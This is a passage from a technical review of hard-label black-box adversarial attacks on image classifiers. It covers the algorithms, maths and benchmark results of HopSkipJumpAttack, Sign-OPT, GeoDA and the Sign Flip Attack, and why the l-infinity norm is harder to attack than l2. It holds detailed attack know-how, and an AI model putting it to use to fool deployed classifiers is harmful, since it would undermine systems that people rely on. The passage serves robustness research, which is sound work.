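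The same tests also measured l∞ distances for the two older attacks that minimise l2, the Boundary Attack and Opt. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, their untargeted medians were 0.234 and 0.271, about 14 and 16 times HopSkipJumpAttack's 0.017. Between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, Opt's l2 distance fell from 33.6 to 5.3, but its l∞ distance fell only from 0.287 to 0.248. An attack can evidently make good progress in l2 while its largest pixel change hardly shrinks.

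Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack in l2 and, in l∞, with the white-box basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. On CIFAR-10, the targeted white-box attacks reached average distances of 0.33 in l2 and 0.014 in l∞, and targeted HopSkipJumpAttack came close to both with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the white-box averages were 0.96 and 0.01. Untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack, which has the easier task, matched them with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but after 20,000 queries the targeted version's distances were still about eleven times as large as the white-box average in l2 and nine times as large in l∞.

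Like the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack works on models whose gradients are useless. On a distilled MNIST network, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, at an l∞ budget of 0.3. An adversarially trained network was much more robust, and at the same budget the attack succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for BIM. Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest that first turned each pixel black or white, which leaves no gradient to use. With the black-or-white cut-off at 0.1, the attack used 1,000 queries to find adversarial examples within an l2 distance of 3 for about 96% of the images.

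### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

The Opt attack searches for the direction d with the smallest boundary distance g(d), but it needs about 12 queries to measure each value of g. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that one query is enough to tell whether g rises or falls. The attacker turns the direction slightly, from d to d + βu, and submits the image that lies at the old distance g(d) in the new direction. If the model still gives the original label, the boundary is further away in that direction and g has risen; if the label is wrong, g has fallen.

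The attack repeats this for Q random vectors and estimates the gradient of g as

(1/Q) · Σ sign[ g(d + βu_q) − g(d) ] · u_q.

It then moves d in the opposite direction, chooses the step size with a line search, and measures the new g by binary search. Cheng and colleagues chose Q = 200 after trying several values. Smaller values made the estimate noisy and slowed the attack, but did not change the distance it eventually reached.

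The price of using only signs is that a direction in which g changes steeply counts no more than one in which it barely changes. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated the resulting accuracy for random vectors at right angles to one another. When Q is much smaller than d, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

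√(2Q/(πd)).

For Q = 200 this gives a cosine of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. Measuring the exact change of g in all 200 directions would raise the cosine by only 25%, to about √(Q/d). Opt spends 240 queries on 20 directions, so even with exact measurements its cosine on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.08, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT with 200 queries.

The formula nearly matches HopSkipJumpAttack's because the two attacks measure closely related quantities. Ma and colleagues prove that the gradient of g is proportional to the gradient of the score margin at the boundary point with respect to the direction. The main difference is that Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from the original image, so they test only changes of direction, while HopSkipJumpAttack also probes towards and away from the original.

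Cheng and colleagues prove that, if g is smooth and the noise in the estimate is symmetric with a single peak, the expected size of the gradient after T steps is of order

√d/√T + d/√Q.

More steps shrink only the first term. The second remains because Q is fixed at 200, so the theorem does not show that the attack as tested reaches a point where the slope is zero. The paper also describes a variant, SVM-OPT, which looks for the shortest vector that agrees with all 200 signs. It takes the same number of queries, and its results were so similar that the group used the simpler sum for the main comparisons.

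The l2 tests used 100 images per dataset. The table gives typical distances, with success rates in brackets. The success rate is the share of images with a distance within 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and within 3 on ImageNet. The distances are described as averages in the paper's caption and as medians in its text, but the success rates fit medians better.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 12,000 | ImageNet, 30,000 | ImageNet, 160,000 |
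|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 3.12 (2.3%) | 0.78 (29%) | 17.4 (17%) | 4.62 (42%) |
| Opt | 0.77 (37%) | 0.33 (61%) | 16.8 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
| Biased Boundary, no surrogate | 0.29 (75%) | 0.24 (80%) | 13.3 (12%) | 12.9 (12%) |
| Sign-OPT | 0.26 (73%) | 0.13 (95%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |

Sign-OPT eventually got closer than the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.51 on ImageNet. It also eventually beat the Biased Boundary Attack, but after 4,000 queries the two were about level on CIFAR-10, and Sign-OPT was still behind on ImageNet, at 23.2 against 16.7.

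Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack gave comparable l2 results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer to the original image, which they attribute to higher variance in HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate. The two accuracy formulas give nearly the same cosine for the same number of probes, so they don't support that explanation. How each attack divides its queries among rounds is at least as plausible an explanation, because HopSkipJumpAttack starts with 100 probes per estimate and Sign-OPT with 200.

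Chen and Gu measured success rates under l∞ budgets, allowing 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.1% of images and Opt on 31.0%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.05 with ResNet-50, the rates were 36.0% and 14.2%. Better gradient estimates therefore helped under an l∞ limit too, even though both attacks were designed for l2. But HopSkipJumpAttack, which has a separate update for l∞, succeeded on 99.7% of the same CIFAR-10 images with the same model and budget, so Sign-OPT's failures there reflect the method more than the norm.

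### GeoDA: treating the boundary as flat

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks curve little near ordinary images. One point on a flat boundary and the direction perpendicular to it describe the boundary completely, so an attacker who knows both can calculate the smallest perturbation that reaches it.

The attack finds a boundary point x_B and estimates the perpendicular direction w much as HopSkipJumpAttack does. It adds Gaussian noise to x_B many times, reverses the noise vectors that bring back the original label, and averages. It then solves

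minimise ‖v‖ subject to w · (x + v) = w · x_B.

The perturbation v has to cover a fixed gap s = w · (x_B − x). Under l2 the shortest way is straight along w, and the distance is s/‖w‖2. Under l∞ every pixel value may change by the same amount c at no extra cost, so the best perturbation moves each of them by c in the direction that helps. Value i then contributes c|wᵢ|, and the smallest sufficient c is s divided by the sum of all |wᵢ|. The solutions are therefore

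v ∝ w for l2, and v ∝ sign(w) for l∞.

Because real boundaries are not quite flat, GeoDA measures how far it must move from the original image in direction v before the label changes. It takes that point as the new x_B and repeats. Unlike HopSkipJumpAttack, which builds each perturbation on the previous one, GeoDA starts from the original image every time. Its l∞ perturbation is always a multiple of a sign vector, unless pixel values are clipped at 0 or 1.

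GeoDA's guarantees apply only to l2. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the attack converges to the smallest l2 perturbation if the directions perpendicular to the boundary are exact and the boundary's radius of curvature exceeds its distance from the original image. Each round then multiplies the remaining excess distance by a roughly constant λ below 1. With a limited number of queries, the estimated directions have errors, but later rounds can correct early ones, so the best plan is to multiply the number of queries by λ^(−2/3) each round. The group chose λ = 0.6 after trying different values on ten images, which makes that factor about 1.4. GeoDA spends 20,000 queries in 14 rounds, compared with 42 rounds for HopSkipJumpAttack. Fewer rounds save time because an attacker can submit all the probes in a round at once.

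The tests used 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-50. The last row restricts the noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns. All figures are medians.

| Attack | l2: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | l∞: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 47.9 | 24.7 | 5.13 | 0.297 | 0.185 | 0.052 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.6 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| GeoDA | 11.8 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
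| GeoDA, smooth noise | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

GeoDA beat HopSkipJumpAttack in both norms, with or without smooth noise, but two details make the size of its lead uncertain. Another table in the GeoDA paper gives the same three l2 medians for GeoDA (11.76, 3.35 and 1.06) but at 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so one set of query counts must be wrong. At 5,000 queries, the distances it gives for HopSkipJumpAttack are also larger than those in the HopSkipJumpAttack paper, by a factor of 1.7 in l2 and 1.8 in l∞. Ordinary GeoDA would not have beaten the HopSkipJumpAttack paper's figures at that query count.

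Ma and colleagues later compared all three attacks in l2 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a vision transformer as the target. These are mean distances for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 19.4 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 25.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| GeoDA | 12.9 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The order of the attacks reverses between 2,000 and 8,000 queries. GeoDA's early lead fits its results on ResNet-50, but on that network it was still ahead after 20,000 queries. Sign-OPT's late advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack matches what Cheng and colleagues found on smaller images.

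Smooth noise helped GeoDA much more in l∞ than in l2. Compared with ordinary noise, it cut the median distance by 64% in l∞ and 25% in l2 after 5,000 queries, and by 67% and 5% after 20,000. The model, the images and the method of estimating w were the same, so much of the l∞ distance that remained with ordinary noise came from how the attack chose its probes. A better choice could remove that part without any extra information from the model.

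## 2020: why l∞ distance proved harder to reduce than l2

Two papers from 2020 started from the difficulty hard-label attacks had with l∞. In *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that existing attacks "perform poorly" under l∞ limits. Chen and Gu argued that this was because researchers had designed the attacks for l2. HopSkipJumpAttack, Opt and Sign-OPT had l∞ extensions, but none was optimised for that norm.

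In Chen and Gu's tests on four undefended networks, Opt and Sign-OPT succeeded on between 14% and 63% of images, while white-box PGD succeeded on every image at the same budgets. Every image therefore had an adversarial example within the budget, and the hard-label attacks failed when their search did not find one.

Chen and Gu's explanation is incomplete. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and only 2,000 queries, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured untargeted success rates of 87.1% for HopSkipJumpAttack, 40.2% for the Boundary Attack and 19.7% for Sign-OPT. They used the l∞ version of every attack that had one. The Boundary Attack had none but still succeeded about twice as often as Sign-OPT, so adapting an attack to l∞ did not guarantee a better result. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still say that methods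 that try to recover the gradient struggle in high dimensions, particularly under l∞.

If we assume a flat decision boundary, we can test each possible reason separately. The calculations below are illustrations, because real boundaries curve and real gradients don't follow a simple distribution.

### The best direction depends on the norm

Suppose that adding δ to an image raises the score margin by w · δ, where w is a vector of weights, and that the label changes once the rise reaches m. This is the problem that GeoDA solves in each round, and the smallest distances that can change the label are

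m/‖w‖2 for l2, and m/‖w‖1 for l∞, where ‖w‖1 = Σ |wᵢ|.

For a linear decision boundary with normal vector w, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is a multiple of w under l2 and a multiple of sign(w) under l∞. The l2 norm is its own dual, but the dual of the l∞ norm is the l1 norm, because ‖w‖1 is the largest value w·δ can take when the perturbation δ has an l∞ norm of 1.

For an image with four pixel values, let w = (3, −1, 2, −2) and m = 0.4. Then ‖w‖2 = √18 ≈ 4.24 and ‖w‖1 = 8.

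| Perturbation | Entries | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for l2 | 0.067, −0.022, 0.044, −0.044 | 0.094 | 0.067 |
| Best for l∞ | 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

The l2 solution makes its largest change where the weight is largest, and that one entry sets its l∞ norm. This norm is 33% above the minimum, while the l2 norm of the l∞ solution is only 6% above the minimum.

The mismatch grows with the size of the image. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution and d = 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, the largest weight is about 3.7 times the root mean square of all the weights. The l2-optimal perturbation then has an l∞ norm about three times the optimum. With ImageNet's 150,528 values, that norm is about 3.7 times the optimum. The l∞-optimal perturbation is only 25% too long in l2, whatever the dimension. Both mismatches are larger when the weights come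 from a distribution with more extreme values. With a Laplace distribution on CIFAR-10, the l2-optimal perturbation has an l∞ norm 4.2 times the optimum, and the l∞-optimal perturbation is 41% too long in l2.

The Boundary Attack's perturbations seem to have roughly this Gaussian shape. In the HopSkipJumpAttack tests by Chen and colleagues, the Boundary Attack's median untargeted distances on ImageNet after 20,000 queries were 2.71 in l2 and 0.030 in l∞. An l2 norm of 2.71 over 150,528 values means a root-mean-square change of 0.007. The largest change was about 4.3 times that, compared with 4.6 times for a Gaussian perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the ratio is 3.9, compared with 3.7 for a Gaussian. These ratios are rough because they are calculated from medians.

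By contrast, Opt's median distances on ImageNet were 5.26 in l2 and 0.248 in l∞, which puts the largest change to a pixel value at about 18 times the root mean square change. If both figures describe similar perturbations, a few pixel values changed far more than the rest. Minimising l2 does little to remove such outliers, because resetting one pixel value that had changed by 0.248 would shorten a perturbation of l2 length 5.26 by only about 0.1%.

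Clipping removes most of this mismatch. On CIFAR-10, again with Gaussian weights, capping every entry of the l2-optimal perturbation at half the size of the largest changes only 6% of the entries and reduces the effect on the margin by 6%. After the perturbation is scaled up to make up for that loss, its l∞ norm is about 1.6 times the optimum, down from three times. Capping at the root mean square instead brings it to 1.2 times the optimum. Direction alone can therefore account for a factor of three or four in an attack that ignores l∞, but for much less in an attack that clips, as the l∞ version of HopSkipJumpAttack does.

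### Noise costs both norms the same share

Hard-label attacks have only a poor estimate ŵ of w. Taking signs can magnify individual errors in ŵ, since a tiny error can turn a small positive entry into a negative one. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w. An l2 step of length ε along ŵ raises the margin by ρε‖w‖2, which is a fraction ρ of the best possible gain, ε‖w‖2.

For the l∞ step, assume that each pair (wᵢ, ŵᵢ) follows a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the weights. Then

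average of wᵢ · sign(ŵᵢ) = ρσ√(2/π), and average of |wᵢ| = σ√(2/π).

The first is how much the sign step gains per pixel value, and the second is the most it could gain. Their ratio is again ρ.

The sign step does this well even though it gets many signs wrong. The share of correct signs is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is two thirds when ρ = 0.5. If the errors fell at random, the wrong third would cancel half of the correct two thirds and leave a third of the best gain. The step actually keeps half, because the errors fall mostly on small weights, where they cost little. With 100 probes on CIFAR-10, where ρ is about 0.14, only 54.5% of the signs are right, but the step keeps 14% of the gain.

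The exact tie depends on the Gaussian assumption. For very noisy estimates, the sign step keeps about 0.8ρ if all the weights have the same size and 1.13ρ if they follow a Laplace distribution. Noise can give either norm a slight advantage, but it can't produce a gap as large as the one in the early tests.

An attack can also succeed with many wrong signs. Liu and colleagues cite experiments with SignHunter, a score-based attack, in which the correct signs for the largest 20–30% of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is plausible under the Gaussian model, where the largest 20–30% of the weights make up 44–58% of ‖w‖1. An attacker who gets those signs right and guesses the rest keeps about half of the best gain, so a budget of roughly twice the smallest possible distance is enough.

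### At a corner, small steps stop working

The best l∞ perturbation for a flat boundary is a corner of the l∞ cube, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that PGD often ends at corners on real networks too. A search that improves a perturbation in small steps has trouble at a corner. Every entry there is +c or −c, so enlarging any entry raises the norm, and shrinking one leaves the norm at c unless all the others shrink too. In the four-pixel example, reducing the first entry from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers w · δ from 0.40 to 0.37, which restores the original label but leaves the largest change at 0.05. The remaining option is to flip an entry's sign, which changes it by 2c.

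An l2 sphere has no corners. The attacker can always take a little from one pixel value and add it to another, and a sideways step of length s from distance r increases the distance only to

√(r² + s²) ≈ r + s²/(2r).

A sideways step of 1% of the distance to the original image increases that distance by 0.005%. As the step length s shrinks, the step's possible benefit shrinks in proportion to s, but the distance it adds shrinks in proportion to s², so very short steps succeed about half the time. The Boundary Attack relies on this when it adjusts its step size.

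At a corner the cost and the benefit shrink together. Suppose the attacker adds +α or −α at random to every pixel value and clips the result to the cube. The outward moves have no effect, so about half the values move inward and the rest stay put. Let ρ now be the share of the best possible effect that the current corner has, w · δ/(c‖w‖1). On average the move loses αρ‖w‖1/2, and chance variation around this average has a standard deviation of α‖w‖2/2. With Gaussian weights, the average loss measured in standard deviations is

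ρ‖w‖1/‖w‖2 ≈ 0.8ρ√d.

The step size α cancels out, so smaller steps don't help. On CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.1, the loss is 4.4 standard deviations, so only about one attempt in 200,000 would strengthen the perturbation. On the l2 sphere, a random sideways step of 1% from an equally good direction would strengthen it 49% of the time.

Estimating the gradient does not remove the problem. Suppose a new estimate would keep a share ρ′ of the best gain if the attacker used it alone. The attacker takes a small step along it from the current perturbation and returns to the same distance. If the errors in the new estimate are independent of those in the current perturbation, the improvement is proportional to

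ρ′(1 − ρ²) for l2, and ρ′ − ρ for l∞ at a corner.

In l2, any estimate better than chance improves the direction, so many poor estimates can add up to a good one. At a corner of the l∞ ball, a step helps only if the new estimate is better than the direction the attack has built from all its earlier estimates. If the current direction has ρ = 0.3 and the new estimate has ρ′ = 0.14, the step helps in l2 but does harm in l∞.

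HopSkipJumpAttack can avoid this problem because its l∞ perturbations need not be exactly at a corner. In round 25, for example, its initial step is a fifth of the current distance, so a pixel value would need about ten full steps in the same direction to move from one limit to the other. Values between the limits reflect the balance of many earlier estimates, much as they do in l2. However, a value in the middle contributes less to changing the label than one at the limit.

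The attacker can also change only a few pixel values at a time. Flipping the signs of k random entries reduces the average loss to about 0.8ρ√k standard deviations. For three entries and ρ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.14 standard deviations, and about 45% of attempts succeed. Moving three entries slightly inward would succeed about as often but make very little progress per query, so it makes sense to change each entry as much as the norm allows.

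An experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues supports this argument. One version of their attack only shrinks the perturbation, by adding noise of +α or −α to every pixel value and then clipping to a limit that is lower by α. At an exact corner the noise has no effect, because every entry ends up at the new limit with its old sign. The search can then only move towards the original image along a fixed line. With 2,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, this version succeeded on 9.1% of images. Adding random sign flips raised the rate to 95.4%.

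A search over signs is easier than the number of corners suggests, which is 2^d, or about 10^925 for a CIFAR-10 image. On a flat boundary each sign contributes separately, so the attacker could test them one by one with d comparisons. On a curved boundary the best choice for one sign depends on the others, and on ImageNet even d comparisons, or 150,528, are too many. However, neighbouring pixels often need the same sign, so an attacker can save queries by changing them together. In a test of score-based search on ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 401 queries on average when each step changed scattered pixel values with independent random signs. They needed 153 when the same number of values formed a square, and 73 when each colour channel in the square also had a single sign.

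### Customary budgets do not compare difficulty

Success rates also depend on the budgets researchers choose. The corners of the l∞ cube lie well beyond the usual l2 budgets, but a perturbation reaches a corner only if it changes every entry by the full l∞ limit. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest reaches the limit while most of the others are still far below it, so the perturbation's l2 norm stays well below that of a corner.

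| | CIFAR-10, l∞ budget 8/255 | ImageNet, l∞ budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 length at a corner | 1.74 | 19.4 |
| Longest Gaussian-shaped perturbation that fits | about 0.47 | about 4.2 |
| Usual l2 budget | 0.5 | 5 |

The customary l2 and l∞ budgets are about equally strict for an attack with Gaussian-shaped perturbations, so l∞ can look no easier than l2. For an attack that uses corners, the l∞ budget is several times looser, which can make l∞ look easy.

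Sign-OPT's results show why such numbers are hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, Chen and Gu measured a 36.0% success rate in l∞ after 10,000 queries. This lies between two l2 results from Cheng and colleagues, 8% after 4,000 queries and 50% after 30,000, so these figures are no evidence that l∞ was harder. The gap was clearer on CIFAR-10, where Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.1% of images within the l∞ budget after 10,000 queries, but on 90% within an l2 budget of 0.5 after 8,000. The two CIFAR-10 networks had the same accuracy, 82.5%, although their architectures differed slightly.

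A fairer test compares a hard-label attack with a strong white-box attack in the same norm. If l∞ is harder to search with labels alone, the hard-label attack should trail the white-box attack by more in l∞ than in l2. The HopSkipJumpAttack paper contains most of the data for this test. The table shows each targeted attack's median distance after 20,000 queries divided by the average distance of a white-box attack (Carlini–Wagner for l2, BIM for l∞). A value of 1 means that the hard-label attack matched the white-box one.

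| Attack | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-10, l∞ | ImageNet, l2 | ImageNet, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11 | 9 |
| Boundary | 1.8 | 2.7 | 43 | 33 |
| Opt | 3.2 | 24 | 56 | 49 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack did about equally well in both norms, while Opt fell much further behind in l∞ than in l2. Both attacks were tested in the same norms, so the difference must come from the methods. On ImageNet, all three attacks were far from the white-box distances, but each was slightly closer in l∞ than in l2.

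Comparing medians with averages makes the hard-label attacks look better than they are if a few images need very large perturbations. BIM is a simple attack, and a stronger white-box attack could find shorter l∞ distances, which would raise the l∞ ratios. Those distances would have to be about a fifth shorter to reverse the ImageNet result for HopSkipJumpAttack.

HopSkipJumpAttack's untargeted distance on ImageNet fell by a smaller factor in l∞ than in l2 because it was already closer to the white-box average in l∞ after 1,000 queries. At that point, its distance was 5.7 times the white-box average in l∞ and 10 times in l2. After 20,000 queries, the ratios were 0.7 and 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted distance fell by a slightly larger factor in l∞ (4.6) than in l2 (4.3).

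### Where l∞ is the easier norm

l∞ can be an advantage for an attacker who knows that good solutions lie at corners, because the attacker needs only one bit for each pixel value, the sign of its change, and a label in an untargeted attack provides one bit. If a point is exactly on a flat boundary, slightly raising one pixel value produces a wrong label when its weight is positive and the original label when it is negative. After d such queries, the attacker knows sign(w), the best l∞ direction. These labels do not solve the l2 problem, because they don't reveal the sizes of the weights. If the weights are Gaussian, moving along sign(w) gives an l2 perturbation 25% longer than necessary. A real attack cannot place a point so exactly on the boundary that changing one pixel value reliably changes the label, but the calculation shows that labels are not inherently better suited to l2.

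Even without a search, a random corner of the cube is more likely to fool a classifier than a random point inside it. The corner typically shifts the margin by ε‖w‖2, while the interior point shifts it by ε‖w‖2/√3, or 42% less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that random corners fooled their CIFAR-10 network more than twice as often as random interior points.

The l∞ limit also applies to each pixel value separately, whereas under an l2 limit all the changes draw on a shared allowance. When the l2 version of Square Attack strengthens the perturbation in one square, it resets another square to the original image to free some of that allowance. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed Square Attack, also observe that the l2 perturbations that attacks typically find are more localised, with large changes to some pixels and very small changes to many others. Methods that search over corners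 are therefore hard to adapt to l2.

In one of their tests, such a method failed badly against a network for MNIST digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist l∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. With an l2 budget of 2.5 and 10,000 queries, SignHunter left the network's robust accuracy at 94.9%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The l2 version of SignHunter considers only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount. An MNIST image has 784 values, so an l2 budget of 2.5 allows a change of just 0.09 to each, far less than the network was trained to resist. Square Attack could concentrate its changes in a few places and make them much larger. SignHunter produced perturbations of the wrong shape for the l2 norm, which is much the same reason that the Boundary Attack and Opt did badly in l∞.

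## 2020: the Sign Flip Attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues presented the Sign Flip Attack at the European Conference on Computer Vision in August 2020. The attack works near the corners of the l∞ cube and never estimates a gradient. In each round it makes two small random changes to the perturbation and tests each with one query.

### One round of the attack

Like HopSkipJumpAttack, the attack starts from an image with a suitable label and brings it close to the original with a binary search. Let δ be the resulting perturbation and c its l∞ norm. Each round then has four steps:

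1. Add +α or −α at random to every entry of δ, and clip all entries to between −(c − α) and c − α. The l∞ norm falls by α.
2. Submit the image. Keep the change if the label is still one the attacker wants, and otherwise undo it.
3. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, about 0.1% of them at first. The l∞ norm stays the same.
4. Submit the image again, and keep or undo the flips by the same rule.

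The attack stops when the l∞ norm reaches the budget ε. Before each query, it clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

A perturbation with four entries shows what happens when c = 0.050 and α = 0.004:

| | Entries | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 0.050, −0.050, 0.020, −0.001 | 0.050 |
| After the noise | 0.046, −0.054, 0.024, 0.003 | 0.054 |
| After clipping at 0.046 | 0.046, −0.046, 0.024, 0.003 | 0.046 |
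| After flipping the second sign | 0.046, 0.046, 0.024, 0.003 | 0.046 |

The noise changes only the last two entries, because the first two were already at the limit. As c falls, more entries reach the limit, and sign flips become almost the only way to change the perturbation's direction.

Shrinking the perturbation generally weakens it, and the flips are meant to offset this without raising the norm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked this in targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using class probabilities from a DenseNet-121 network, which are hidden from the attack. Every successful shrinking step lowered the probability of the target class and raised that of the original class. Some successful flips did the opposite. The image kept the target label after 49.3% of the shrinking steps and 24.2% of the flips.

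The test for keeping a flip is crude because it only checks the label. When the image is well inside the target class's region, even a harmful flip leaves the label unchanged, so the attack keeps it. Each successful shrinking step tends to bring the image closer to the boundary, where a harmful flip is likely to restore the original label and be rejected. Shrinking therefore helps the attack filter out harmful flips, and good flips allow further shrinking.

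### Adaptive settings and lower resolution

The noise size α starts at 0.004, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image. Every ten rounds, the attack multiplies α by a fixed factor such as 1.5 if more than 70% of recent shrinking steps succeeded, and divides it by the same factor if fewer than 30% did.

The flip probability starts at 0.001 for every entry, or about three flips at a time on CIFAR-10. It goes up or down by 0.001 according to the same two thresholds, but stays between 0.0001 and 0.01, which on CIFAR-10 means an average of between 0.3 and 31 flips. The 24.2% success rate on DenseNet-121 is below the lower threshold, so the rule would tend to lower the probability towards its minimum.

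The attack also adjusts the flip probability of each entry individually. After each successful flip step, it lowers the probability by 0.0001 for the entries it has just flipped and raises it by the same amount for all others. This makes the attack slightly less likely to undo a flip that has just worked.

On ImageNet, the attack draws both the noise and the flips on a grid with half the image's height and width, 112×112 for a 224×224 image. It then enlarges them by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. An entry of the full image changes sign if any flipped entry of the small grid contributes to it. With the usual form of interpolation, one flip on the small grid changes a 4×4 block of values in one colour channel, so at the initial flip probability of 0.1%, about 0.4% of the values in the full image change sign.

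### Evidence that the signs matter

Before building the attack, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of random guessing on CIFAR-10. In untargeted attacks, random corners of the l∞ cube succeeded 43.0% of the time, and random points inside the cube succeeded 18.2% of the time. Both have random signs, so the gap reflects the size of the changes.

A second experiment tested the signs directly. The sign match rate of two perturbations is

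r(δ, δ′) = (1/d) · Σ sign(δᵢ) · sign(δ′ᵢ).

The match rate between two perturbations is 1 if all their signs agree, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers used 20 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that fooled the classifier, then tested corners of the l∞ cube whose signs matched it to different degrees. As the match rate rose, the probability of the original class fell and that of the target class (or, in untargeted attacks, of the strongest wrong class) rose. All the corners were equally far from the original image, so the size of the perturbation can't explain this result.

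Guessing whole sign vectors at random is an impractical way to find one that closely matches the gradient's signs. Liu and colleagues bound the number of random sign vectors an attacker must draw to find one with a given cosine to the gradient. For an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the bound gives at least 1.5 × 10¹³ draws. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 50 million, but that is still far too many, so an attack has to improve the match a few signs at a time.

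The attack benefits from the many sign vectors that work for a single image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 adversarial perturbations for each of 1,000 ImageNet images by running PGD from random starting points. For 87.8% of the images in targeted attacks and 82.5% in untargeted attacks, every pair of perturbations had a match rate below 0.1, which means that fewer than 55% of their signs agreed. They concluded that the attack's current perturbation is probably already fairly close to one of these solutions.

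The low match rates don't require many unrelated solutions, though. Suppose there is a single ideal sign vector, and two perturbations each match it at a rate of 0.3, with independent errors. Their expected match with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Many pixel values may matter so little that their signs under PGD are effectively random.

The group also plotted the match rate during attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose steadily. This is weak evidence, because they made the reference perturbation by running PGD from the attack's own final result, and an attack's perturbation usually becomes more similar to its final result as the attack proceeds.

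### Why most flips fail

The match rate also explains why the attack changes so few signs at once. If the current rate is r, the number of wrong signs is m = (1 − r)d/2. Flipping k random entries improves the match only if more than half of them were wrong, which has probability

P = Σ C(m, i) · C(d − m, k − i) / C(d, k), summed over all i greater than k/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The table gives this probability on CIFAR-10 for three flips, the initial average, and for 31, the average at the upper limit.

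| Current match rate | 3 flips | 31 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.1% |

Flips become less likely to succeed as the perturbation improves, because fewer wrong signs remain to correct. The drop is greatest for large groups, since their share of wrong signs is rarely far from the average. The formula only approximates the real success rate, because it counts all signs equally and some pixel values affect the label much more than others.

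The Sign Flip Attack can work with a low success rate because each attempt uses one query. With a limit of 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it can complete almost 1,000 rounds, while HopSkipJumpAttack completes about eight with its standard schedule.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 test used an undefended ResNet-18 network and the 953 of the first 1,000 test images that it classified correctly. The l∞ budget was 0.031. Untargeted attacks could use 2,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks could use 10,000. In targeted attacks, the target was the next class in the dataset's numbering, and all methods started from the same perturbation.

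| Attack | Untargeted success | Median queries | Targeted success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign Flip | 95.4% | 282 | 99.4% | 1,246 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 87.1% | 503 | 86.9% | 3,197 |
| Boundary | 40.2% | 660 | 47.5% | 4,338 |
| Sign-OPT | 19.7% | 730 | 21.5% | 5,438 |
| Evolutionary | 19.4% | 1,076 | 38.0% | 3,611 |
| Label-Only | not tested | | 0.2% | 3,533 |
| Sign Flip without the flips | 9.1% | | 0.2% | |

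The last row gives the result of an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Without the flips, the attack did worse than guessing random corners, so almost all of its success comes from the flips.

HopSkipJumpAttack is the most informative comparison because it has its own l∞ update. In the untargeted test, the Sign Flip Attack failed on about a third as many images as HopSkipJumpAttack. In the targeted test, it failed on about 6 images, compared with about 125 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Its median query count was also about half of HopSkipJumpAttack's or less, even though that median includes harder images on which HopSkipJumpAttack failed.

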